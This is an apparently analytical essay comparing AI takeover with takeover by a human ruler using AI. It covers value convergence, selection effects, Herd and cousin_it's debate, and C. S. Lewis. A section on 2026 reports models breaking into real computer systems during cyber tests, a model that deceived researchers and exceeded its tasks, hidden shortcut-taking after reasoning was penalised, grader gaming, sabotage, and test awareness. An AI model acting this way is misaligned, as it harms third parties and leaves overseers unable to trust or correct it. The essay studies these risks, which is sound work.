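Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to think today's agreement is shallower than it looks. Health and money help with almost any goal, so people can agree to pursue them without agreeing on what they are for. Once everyone had plenty of both, someone who valued pleasure above all might want a life of unbroken bliss, which would horrify someone who valued achievement. People also conform under pressure, but nobody could press a permanent ruler the way the American government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. The Church did so in 1890, and most Mormons now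 disapprove of the practice.

Another reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Many moral disputes turn out to be about facts, and good advice from AI could settle a lot of them. If reflection does lead to agreement, a dictator might also work out what was best and do it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

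The essay is sceptical that moral reflection would lead people to the same values. People's values may be close now only because they have done very little moral reflection so far. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in directions one degree apart will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but almost 3 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. People would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and when to let an argument override them. The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries is weak evidence of convergence, since it might owe a lot to which countries industrialised first and won the big wars.

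If there are objective moral truths, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but they may not act on them. The truth might seem bizarre to them, or following it might mean giving up too much. Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would converge "convenient" and says nobody has properly defended it. Convergence would also help only if the ruler actually reflected on their values.

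The convergence reply can also weaken the case for fearing AI much more than people. If reason leads every thinker to the same values, a misaligned AI might reach them too, and would be less frightening. The reply favours human rulers only if reflection leads humans to similar values because they have similar starting points that an AI does not share.

### Values that leave room for others

A ruler might also want things that are easy to provide, such as palaces, admiration and a very long life. A tiny part of a solar system's resources would be enough for these, and he could leave the rest to everyone else. On this view, the most powerful agent need not push everything as far as it can towards its own goal.

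Compromise can work even between people with very different ideals. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* calls a moral view "easygoing" if many possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one, and "fussy" if very few would. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a deal in which easygoing people keep the Milky Way and utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible take all the other galaxies within reach, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

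Some desires have no natural limit, though. A ruler might collect galaxies, or want more shrines to himself than any rival has. Today's billionaires also keep most of their wealth. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and donate about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return.

Similar values can make sharing harder. Two people who worship different gods may want the same land for their temples, while either could easily reach a deal with someone who mainly cares about forests. Deals also require each side to have something to offer. A ruler who controls everything has no need to bargain, so his subjects would get what he doesn't want only if he chose to give it to them.

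Carlsmith asks why developers couldn't give an AI limited desires, if such desires would make a human ruler safer. Some unintended AI goals may already take little to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its work highly, which developers could arrange with very few resources. Satisfying this desire would not help much if the AI also had ambitious goals.

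The argument also assumes that somebody has to end up in charge of everything. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), rejects this as an aim for AI development and would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI could have somewhat strange values and still be safe, because refusing to do certain things is different from pursuing a goal to its extreme. For example, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty will both tell the truth in nearly every situation.

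Much the same is true of politicians. Voters don't need a president whose values are exactly right as long as he leaves office when he loses. This is a way to avoid a permanent ruler, but it doesn't help people who already have one.

### Is fear of AI mostly fear of the future?

Hanson thinks people are wrong to fear AI so much more than they fear their own descendants. He argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this change could become more than fifty times faster within about a century. Our descendants would then soon have values very unlike ours, even without advanced AI. They would be more powerful than we are, and some of us might live to meet them.

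Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024) identifies two claims behind Hanson's view. The first is that AI systems will be more like us than people fear, because companies will design them for jobs that humans do now and laws will restrain them. The second is that future humans will be less like us than people assume. If both claims are right, fearing AI more than our descendants is mostly prejudice against outsiders.

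Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI that fits into a human economy will have human values. Laws also might not restrain AI systems for long if the systems held most of the real power.

He takes the claim about future humans more seriously, but draws a different lesson from it. Suppose our descendants' values would drift until their world seemed worthless to us, even after we fully understood it. If we care how the future goes, that would be a reason to try harder to influence it, but it wouldn't make AI any less dangerous.

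Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. We are, but Carlsmith doesn't think this settles much, since beings who loved causing pain would be just as glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after careful thought, would be glad that they had left our values alone. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson doesn't think reasoning caused most of the change in values. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might be appalled by us however long they thought about it, and it is hard to see why we should follow their example and leave our descendants' values alone.

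Carlsmith's reply is more logical, but a ruler could easily abuse it. Anyone sure of their own values could claim that value drift gave them the right to set everyone else's permanently. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling future people, and says we can try to avoid a worthless future without locking in our present opinions.

Hanson's comparison is also less reassuring about rulers than about descendants. Most people in a culture that has drifted share its new values, whereas the subjects of a ruler who drifts on his own have to live with values that may be his alone.

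### Differences that remain

Human rulers have bodies, childhoods and brains much like those of their subjects. Carlsmith accepts that this similarity matters, but says no one has shown that it is enough to keep people's values close when someone takes them to extremes. An AI shares less with us, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it concepts such as honesty early in training. Evolution, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. An AI can still understand honesty without caring about it, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems built with current methods will have quite alien motives.

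We also know more about the range of human rulers than about the range of AI rulers. Records of human rulers go back about five thousand years and include saints, fools and mass murderers, while no AI has ever governed a country. But no human has ruled with the help of a superintelligence. All the evidence about people comes from situations where their power was limited, which is when people with different goals are most likely to act alike.

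A single round of training can change how an AI behaves, while a person's character usually takes years to shift. Copies of an AI also share its flaws, but that doesn't mean they would act together. A reader replying to Carlsmith points out that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have little sense of being on the same side. An AI that tried to organise a revolt would also risk approaching another AI that reported it. Another reader answers that this assumes many of the AI systems are already on our side.

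The clearest advantage with AI is that developers can test and inspect a system and retrain it if they dislike the results, which nobody can do to a politician. The system may not need to think like a human to pass those tests. Software that recognises cats makes some mistakes no person would, yet it usually works well on new photographs, and Carlsmith thinks an AI with odd motives might follow instructions about as reliably. He worries much more about an AI that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. In late 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that he had not yet seen especially worrying cases of AI systems going rogue to pursue strange goals, though he warned that this could change fast. Once an AI had secure power, it could refuse retraining just as a human ruler could.

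A misaligned AI could kill everyone, either because they were in its way or because it had another use for the resources that keep them alive. Most human rulers want some people around, if only their families and admirers, and even the Khmer Rouge wanted a country of farmers. People who survived under a human ruler might still be miserable, so this difference doesn't settle which kind of takeover would be worse. But they could have children, and some of those children might live under a ruler who had changed his mind.

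## Would rule by a few people be better or worse than rule by AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person using AI. People who worry about AI often assume the opposite. Davidson published the argument as a rough research note, and readers on LessWrong have attacked almost every step of it.

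### Why AI might behave better on average

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and have children, and many people still benefit from them in their own lives. AI developers try not to reward these traits. An AI first learns from a vast amount of human writing, which includes plenty of malice, but developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters prefer answers that seem kind, honest and helpful. Developers can also record everything an AI does and read the reasoning it writes down, whereas parents and police can't see what people are thinking. In early 2025, Davidson thought AI systems were already much more patient, honest and selfless than people.

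He also expects AI to make fewer terrible blunders than human rulers would. Any ruler of the world would have to deal with threats and with technologies that could destroy everything, and an AI clever enough to take over would probably handle them well. Human rulers with an AI adviser could do just as well, but only if they followed its advice.

Davidson has a serious doubt about his own argument. Developers may train future systems mostly on tasks that a computer scores, such as programming. This would reward an AI for making steady progress, using resources well and skipping anything the task doesn't require. An AI that came to value these things for their own sake could run a very efficient world with little in it that people would care about. The risk would vary by industry, since an AI counsellor would get far more practice at kindness than an AI that managed warehouses. Davidson suggests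 training AIs that write code in simulated companies, where they would sometimes lose marks for treating colleagues or customers badly.

### Why a takeover is bad news about the ruler

Even if the average AI is kinder than the average person, an AI ruler might not be kinder than a human one. Either ruler would have seized power, which decent people and well-trained AI systems mostly wouldn't do, so neither would be typical of its group.

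Davidson illustrates the problem with two bell curves, one for how good a person's values might be and one for an AI's. The AI curve has a higher average, but it is much wider because we know roughly how people vary and much less about what a future AI will want. If only agents with very bad values seize power, the AI systems that do so could be worse than the people, because more of the AI curve lies at the far bad end.

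He then takes back part of this, because an agent with wonderful goals might still seize power to achieve them. Whether it does depends less on those goals than on its respect for the law and for other people's freedom. So a takeover would be strong evidence that an AI wasn't corrigible (willing to let people correct it or switch it off), but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals. Developers might teach an AI to care about people but fail to make it accept their control.

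We could infer more about a ruler's character from a human takeover than from an AI takeover. Davidson expects a person who seized control of the world to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and possibly vengeful or sadistic. Like Herd, he allows that someone who already owned everything would have less reason to behave badly.

One reader noted that the title is only that human takeover *might* be worse than AI takeover, and thought after reading the arguments that human takeover would probably be better.

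### The selection effect in numbers

Invented numbers can show how much depends on Davidson's correction. Suppose we score the values of people and AI, with higher scores for better values. People's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI's scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so AI's values are better on average but less predictable.

Suppose only agents that score below −1 seize power. That is one standard deviation below average in both groups, so 16% of each qualify. The lowest 16% of a bell curve are on average 1.525 standard deviations below its mean, so the people who seize power average 0 − 1.525, or about −1.5, and the AI systems that do average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.1. Although AI systems have the better average overall, those that seize power are worse on average than the people who do, only because AI values are more spread out.

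Suppose that willingness to seize power depends only partly on values, and that the most willing 16% of each group seize it. If willingness has a correlation of *r* with bad values, the average for those who seize power is *r* × 1.525 standard deviations below the average for their group. With a correlation of 0.8, the people who seize power average −0.8 × 1.525, or about −1.2. With a correlation of 0.3, the AIs that seize power average 1 − 0.3 × 2 × 1.525, or about 0.1. AI rulers are again better on average, by a wide margin.

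| Who seizes power | Average score, people | Average score, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below −1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Most willing 16% (correlations 0.8 and 0.3) | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| Same, but AI's correlation is also 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Same as the 0.8 and 0.3 case, but AI's standard deviation is 5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Most willing 0.1% (correlations 0.8 and 0.3) | −2.7 | −1.0 |

If the other numbers stay the same, AI remains better on average until its correlation reaches about 0.73. But when AI averages 0.1 and people average −1.2, about 5% of the AI systems that seize power still score below −3, compared with under 1% of the people. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid the very worst values might therefore prefer a human ruler, even though the typical AI ruler was better.

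AI's curve is wide mostly because we don't know what AI systems want, not because millions of systems with different values already exist. A million copies of one model would probably all fall at about the same point. If researchers learned more about what AI systems want, the curve would narrow even if the systems didn't change.

The comparison also depends on how people seize power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader considers people who steal a powerful AI from the company that built it. These thieves would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or a government, which would select especially strongly for bad values. If companies guarded their systems well, the people in control would probably be much better than the thieves.

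### Is the kindness real?

Several readers deny that AIs have better values on average. One argues that any AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so training couldn't select for good goals. On this view, we should expect such an AI's values to be bad even before it takes over, so a takeover shouldn't make us think much worse of them.

Another reader thinks Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy, but not if it is hard. The disagreement probably depends mostly on this question. If ordinary training reliably produces kind AI, a system that escapes human control may still be fairly kind. But if training mostly teaches AI to get high scores, its kindness to customers is little evidence of how it would act if it controlled a planet.

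Davidson also expects AI to care about things that people can understand, because humans and AI learn many of the same concepts from the same world. A critic in the LessWrong discussion objects that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, an image classifier trained to find tumours learned to look for measuring rulers, because medical photographs of tumours often include them. Someone replies that this shows an AI may not care about what we tell it to care about, which is different from caring about something we have no words for. The critic accepts the point, but expects the accidental goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand than "find rulers". However, an AI pursuing a goal that people easily understand could still create a world that nobody wants.

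In the longest exchange about kindness, one reader compares Claude, Anthropic's AI, to an alien that has landed on Earth, learned our language and realised that we will kill it if it isn't nice. Others reply that if Claude plays a kind character in every situation that matters, it is kind, and that nobody has shown it would turn nasty if it believed it ruled the world. The first reader concedes that the current Claude probably wouldn't. But a future system that ruled the world would be far more capable and in a situation unlike anything in its training, so today's good behaviour might not carry over.

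People and AI also haven't faced the same temptations. A reader who had seen AI systems play economic games guesses that Claude is more altruistic than the typical Westerner, and that most other models are about as altruistic as people or slightly less so. But the AI systems in those games had no money to lose and couldn't have used any they won.

### How AI models behaved in 2026

By 2026 developers had much more experience, some of it bad, with AI systems working alone on long tasks. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43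 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Claude models also broke into real computer systems on four occasions after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026), so such incidents seem to be very rare in its records as a whole. But all four, like the incidents in AISI's exercise, happened in cybersecurity tests where the models were connected to the open internet and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The circumstances of a system in a position to take over the world would probably be more like those tests than like most of the activity in Anthropic's records.

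Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. These faults are close to what Davidson feared from training on automatically scored work, although the incidents don't prove that such training was the cause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that the company first told Congress that a misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim.

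In September OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar 2026). OpenAI's tests caught a model whose deception failed, but they might have missed one that was better at deceiving.

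Google's experience also casts doubt on Davidson's hope that developers can monitor what an AI is thinking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had partly taught it not to mention them. Google's finished model, Gemini 4 Argon, however, didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

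Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" during 2026, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

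METR considered the 2026 models safe because they weren't capable enough to take over the world, a reason that would not apply to any AI that did.

Davidson's description of AI as kind and honest now looks too generous. It still fits most conversations with these systems, but less so when they are working alone towards a difficult goal. The faults that developers found, though, were mostly recklessness, rule-breaking and dishonesty. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a test has shown little respect for the stranger, but it hasn't shown any wish to hurt them. Davidson's claim that AI is less likely than people to be sadistic therefore still largely holds.

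### What could settle the numbers?

To estimate the averages, researchers could give people and AI systems the same chances to gain by breaking rules or hurting someone. Several groups have built such tests for AI systems. In *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, including taking a role too seriously. Nobody has tested human employees in the same situations, so we don't know whether they would do better or worse.

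The range of possible outcomes is easier to study, because developers keep producing new models. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do so at all. If models from one company differ this much, a single reassuring result shouldn't much narrow the range of outcomes we expect from rule by AI.

The ranking of the two groups in the example depends on the correlation between seizing power and having bad values, which is the factor researchers know least about. They would need to find out whether the AI systems most willing to defy their developers also treat people worst. Simulations by Anthropic offer a hint that an AI can defy its developers without having bad values. Some models secretly sabotaged a project, while others intervened without permission but openly admitted it, which suggests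 better values than hiding it. A more direct test would be to train many copies of an AI, deliberately weaken their acceptance of human control, and see how much their other values changed.

The weak correlations described earlier between dark personality traits and becoming a leader suggest that the figure for people is well below 0.8. If it were only 0.16, as it is for narcissism, the people who seized power would average about −0.2, close to AI's 0.1. But how people win ordinary promotions is a poor guide to who carries out coups, and 0.8 might be closer to the truth for someone prepared to take over the world.

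An AI may behave better when it knows it is being tested, which weakens all these tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore measure whether models can tell a test from real use as well as whether they sabotage safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Testing human rulers poses a similar problem, since nobody can safely give someone absolute power to see what happens.

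### Extinction, cruelty and an empty future

The clearest reason to prefer a human ruler is the lower risk of extinction, because almost nobody wants to wipe out humanity. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks this is less reassuring than it sounds, since past conquerors needed other people. If Hitler could have replaced anyone he liked with an AI, the participant suggests, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. An opponent replies that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, and that machines wouldn't satisfy them. The counterargument is that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

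Even in the Hitler example, about 400 million people could survive, and a later government might treat their descendants better. Some readers think a human ruler would be easier to influence or outlive than a superintelligence. Others point out that a human ruler would ask his own superintelligence how to prevent that.

The risk of deliberate cruelty is a reason to prefer rule by AI to rule by a few people. People hurt one another out of revenge, envy, religious zeal and sexual desire, and some enjoy it. Very few goals that an AI might acquire by accident would require anyone to suffer for long. An AI that had a use for our atoms would have no reason to keep us alive and in pain. Few of the notorious rulers discussed earlier seem to have wanted suffering for its own sake, but one immortal ruler who did could do more harm than all of them. For this reason, some readers would rather humanity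 died out than lived under certain people.

Whoever controls the future could also waste it without being cruel, by using nearly all its resources for something worthless. This risk seems higher with AI, especially if training makes it care about efficiency more than people. Davidson thinks even such an AI would probably care somewhat about being helpful and honest, and would create a good deal of value despite wasting much of the future. One reader argues that few human tyrants have strong views about other galaxies, so life might be bad near the ruler but fine everywhere else. Another objects that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect all the matter they could reach, leaving none for other people to use as they liked.

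Whether rule by a few people is better or worse than rule by AI depends on how bad cruelty is relative to the loss of everything good. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction or an empty future is worth 0, and AI rule has an even chance of either result. AI rule is then worth 0.5 on average. Suppose human rule has a 95% chance of a good future and a 5% chance of lasting, deliberate cruelty, worth −*c*. Human rule is then worth 0.95 − 0.05*c* on average, which is less than 0.5 when *c* is more than 9. Under these assumptions, someone who thinks a cruel future is more than nine times as bad as a good future is good should prefer AI rule, even though it is ten times as likely to end badly.

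The choice between a human dictator and a rogue AI is too narrow for anyone deciding whether to work on alignment, because success could also leave a government, or many people, in control of AI. Another reader adds that one more researcher matters most where alignment narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails, and that a nearly aligned AI is more likely than most to have kept some human values. The failures that such work might prevent therefore look less terrible than the average AI takeover, but the alternative to them may be much better than rule by one person.

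## Would a ruler with secure power become better or worse?

The example above used an invented 5% chance of lasting cruelty under human rule. Seth Herd gave an actual estimate in his 2026 debate with the LessWrong writer cousin_it. If one of the people most likely to gain control of an obedient superintelligence did so, he thinks there would be a 1 to 10% chance of a horrible outcome and a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good one. He expects most such rulers to become better people the longer they rule.

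cousin_it expects them to get worse. The two men exchanged private drafts for about a month, rewrote their statements roughly ten times to answer each other, and published them still disagreeing. Both would rather that nobody built a superintelligence that obeys one person.

### Herd's case for secure power

Herd accepts that power has usually made people worse, but he attributes this to the struggle for power. Most kings knew that if they lost the throne, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families, which gave them good reason to be suspicious and ruthless. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and would give up almost nothing by being generous.

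The ruler would also have a superintelligent adviser with no career to protect. Herd thinks it would flatter him only if he asked it to, because a system that can out-plan everyone must be very good at telling truth from fiction. People usually don't notice when they deceive themselves, but a ruler who ordered his AI to go easy on him would remember giving the order.

Herd's ruler also has centuries to think. He would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. Few people could hold a grudge for hundreds of years, and most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. The ruler's subjects might have to celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour for a millennium, but Herd thinks they could tolerate this.

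Herd says that secure power "purifies", by which he means that a ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent. He admits this is good only if they were good on balance to begin with. A mostly kind person might lose his remaining prejudices, but by the same logic a sadist might lose what pity he has.

Much therefore depends on who becomes ruler. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. Suppose that sadism follows a bell curve, that anyone in the most sadistic 1% would create a horrible future as ruler, and that the ruler is one in a million in success at gaining power. If the correlation between sadism and success is 0.07, the figure given earlier for psychopathy and leadership, the ruler has about a 2% chance of belonging to that 1%. The chance rises to about 10%, the top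 of Herd's range, at a correlation of 0.23, and to about a third at 0.4. His estimate is reasonable if people reach absolute power in much the way they win promotions, but it looks too low if they have to fight for it.

Herd says that psychology supports his view only indirectly and that he found almost no other careful work on the question. The laboratory studies described earlier can't settle it.

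### cousin_it's case against it

cousin_it relies on history, in which subjects usually fared worse when their rulers were less accountable. A ruler rich enough to spare some territory for his favourite creatures might not choose us. He could design new ones, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone could impose his ideology on them, as the Soviet Union did when it tried to create a new kind of person.

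cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would have an honest adviser. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he thinks they now want the same from AI. His example is the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. With a flattering AI, a ruler could lose touch with reality, and his moral views might change until other people seemed less important to him, or even less real.

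Herd's argument about truth and fiction doesn't fully answer this question, because a superintelligence that had to know the truth wouldn't have to tell the ruler. He might insist on accurate reports about weapons and harvests but prefer not to hear about his own character, and one AI could easily satisfy both wishes. In a note to his essay, Herd concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they might tell their AI to flatter them too.

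The two also disagree about what ordinary selfishness would do in a very rich world. cousin_it thinks history sets a low upper limit on how good people are by nature, since rich countries still tolerate homelessness they could easily prevent. Herd replies that even 1% of such an economy would make everyone richer than anyone has ever been. cousin_it answers that competition between rulers can use up any amount of wealth.

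Herd says that he would agree with cousin_it if he didn't expect such abundance. Herd mostly describes a ruler who has already beaten everyone else, while cousin_it mostly describes rulers who still have rivals. Both could be right, in which case the danger would be greatest before anyone had won, and years of that struggle would have shaped the winner.

In *alignment to evil*, another online discussion, one commenter says that power almost always seems to make people worse in practice. Someone replies that knowledge, rather than power, would improve a permanent dictator, who would have lifetimes to learn from his AI if he weren't totally unwilling. This depends on his being willing, since nobody could make him learn.

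### Why would a ruler try to improve?

A reader of the debate argues that comfort makes people complacent. Moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people rarely seek out. Wealth and leisure lead fewer people to self-improvement than someone living centuries ago might have predicted. Many try entertainment and shopping first, and turn to the hard work only when those stop helping. A superintelligence could provide a ruler with distractions that never stopped helping. The ruler could ask it for a painless route to moral growth, but the reader thinks it wouldn't occur to most people to ask.

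Herd finds it hard to believe that anyone would settle for an unimaginative future and never change their mind. The reader compares this to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would live without God and never try worshipping him. The outcome that seems to Herd like the natural end of a long life may just be the one Herd would want.

Herd answers that the ruler's values don't need to change. He thinks an average person's values would produce good results if that person had enough power and intelligence, since the ruler would only have to tell his AI to make people's lives better. This is a strong reply to the point about complacency, because even a very lazy ruler could give that order. But his essay also argues that centuries of reflection will matter more than the values a ruler starts with. If the reflection is optional, the outcome depends on those starting values and on their not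 getting worse.

A ruler may also see no need to improve. Another commenter sarcastically describes good people who would never allow torture, only "incentives" for bad people to fix themselves, and who have their AI rephrase the policy until they feel comfortable with it. Herd suggests that selfish people could enjoy life more as they behaved better, but then says he isn't sure anyone should design such pressures. The commenter thinks Herd's suggestion shows how a well-meaning person talks himself into coercion, and asks why an AI would help a ruler who believes he is already good.

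Physical safety might not make the ruler feel secure either. Many people today are in no physical danger but still worry about what others think of them, so one reader expects a dictator to control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agrees that this is a concern, but thinks worrying about reputation is much less stressful than fearing torture. He also thinks the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. The ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him, which Herd says needn't harm them much.

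That last suggestion undermines Herd's case. He calls direct control of people's thoughts pretty obviously evil, and his argument relies on criticism to help the ruler grow, but subjects who had to admire the ruler would have no criticism to offer.

Even a perfectly honest AI adviser would have to decide which truths to mention, so it could still lead the ruler to a new religion, as described earlier. Another AI might instead point out that he has contradicted something he said yesterday and offer to help him reconcile the two statements. The reader who raised the point about complacency thinks today's AI systems tend to look for contradictions because of the kind of people who made them. Herd's protection against flattery is that the ruler would have to ask for it, but he wouldn't have to ask for a frame, which would be there from the first conversation.

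### C. S. Lewis and the people who design values

Herd's ruler improves by examining his own values. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis, however, thought that a person who could redesign values at will would have nothing left to judge them by. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines a generation that uses selective breeding, propaganda and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleases. In practice, a few hundred "Conditioners" would hold this power over billions. Their descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would already have decided how those descendants would use them.

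Parents and teachers have always shaped children's values, but Lewis thinks they used to pass on a moral law that also bound them. He calls this law the Tao, after the Chinese word for the Way. He compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

The Conditioners know how to produce any sort of conscience, so they have to decide which sort people should have. Each standard they might use to decide is itself one of the things they have to choose. They can't appeal to duty, because they are deciding whether anyone should go on feeling a sense of duty. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, because they are also deciding whether people should care about that.

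Lewis says the Conditioners will still act, because some desires don't depend on a belief that they are right. A man with an itch wants to scratch it whatever he believes about ethics. The Conditioners will therefore follow whichever impulse is strongest, and their impulses will depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Some of these impulses may be kind, but the Conditioners will have no reason to encourage them over the others. Lewis guesses that they will come to hate the people they have made, out of envy for lives that at least seem to have a meaning.

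Lewis says that even a perfectly decent person would face the same problem, so he is not talking about power corrupting people. If he is right, a ruler's values would wander at random with nothing to pull them back, as in the model of a ruler with no tie to his people. An honest adviser couldn't help, because the adviser would have no standard to appeal to.

Carlsmith, in a 2024 essay on Lewis's book, replies that in much of this Lewis is warning about what would follow if there were no objective moral law, which gives us no reason to think that there is one. He also denies that these consequences would follow. Someone who believes that his values are a product of nature still has them. If he could make himself love suffering instead of joy, he could refuse because he would then create more suffering and less joy. Lewis would object that this uses the love of joy to justify itself. Carlsmith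 accepts this, and thinks that if there is no moral law, people have only ever been able to judge their values by those same values.

He also rejects the idea that choosing the values of future people always enslaves them. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. A bystander can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Bob's values have a cause, but so do everyone's, and Bob is as free as anyone else to act on his. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to make her more like Bob would be different, because she would already exist and wouldn't want it.

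None of this excuses a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, which Carlsmith gives as an example of what tyranny might still look like. He also thinks Lewis identified a real problem. A young child has few settled values for a parent to respect, so somebody has to shape those values, and without a moral law it is harder to say how teaching differs from conditioning. But belief in a moral law isn't enough to prevent tyranny, because a ruler who was certain he knew that law might feel entitled to rewrite everyone who disagreed.

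Carlsmith's reply refutes the claim that a ruler *must* fall back on impulse, but it gives much less support to the idea that he would improve. A ruler who loves domination can treat that love as a reason to keep it, just as one who loves joy can. A ruler torn between the two might still decide by mood, much as Lewis feared.

### Which comes first, reflection or a closed mind?

Herd's argument relies on a secure ruler having almost unlimited time. If there is some chance each year that he starts to reflect seriously, it seems he must do so eventually. But he might first make his beliefs unshakeable, like the zealot described earlier.

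Suppose each year there is a chance *g* that the ruler begins open reflection, following the arguments wherever they lead, and a chance *b* that he closes his mind for good. Whichever happens first determines the outcome. For reflection to come first in year *n*, neither event can have happened in the previous *n* − 1 years, so the probability is (1 − *g* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *g*. Adding this up over every possible year gives a total probability of *g*/(*g* + *b*) that reflection comes first.

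| Yearly chance of starting to reflect | Yearly chance of closing his mind | Reflecting by year 100 | Closed by year 100 | Reflection ever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 52% | 26% | 67% |
| 1% | 4% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A ruler with unlimited time is certain to reflect only in the first row. In the last row, a ruler who lives for a million years is no more likely to reflect than one who lives for a few centuries, because within a few centuries he has almost certainly either reflected or closed his mind. In the long run, only the ratio of the two yearly chances matters. Doubling the chance of reflection would raise the 20% to 33%, and so would halving the chance that he closes his mind.

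The chances could also change as he rules. If comfort dulled his curiosity, so that his yearly chance of reflecting started at 1% and halved every ten years, he would have only about an 18% chance of ever reflecting, even if he never closed his mind.

Nobody knows the real values of *g* and *b*. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to bind himself to a fixed set of values, because doing so would limit his freedom. But in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought points out that leaving one's values open can look reckless. A liberal ruler wouldn't want to risk fascism later, for example, and a fascist would feel the same about liberalism. MacAskill also expects a dictator to reflect less than other people. We often reconsider our views because we have to defend them to people who reject them, and a dictator can avoid such people.

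Reflection could also lead an open-minded ruler to close their mind. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility of ideas that usually convert anyone who considers them and then make that person less willing to change their mind again.

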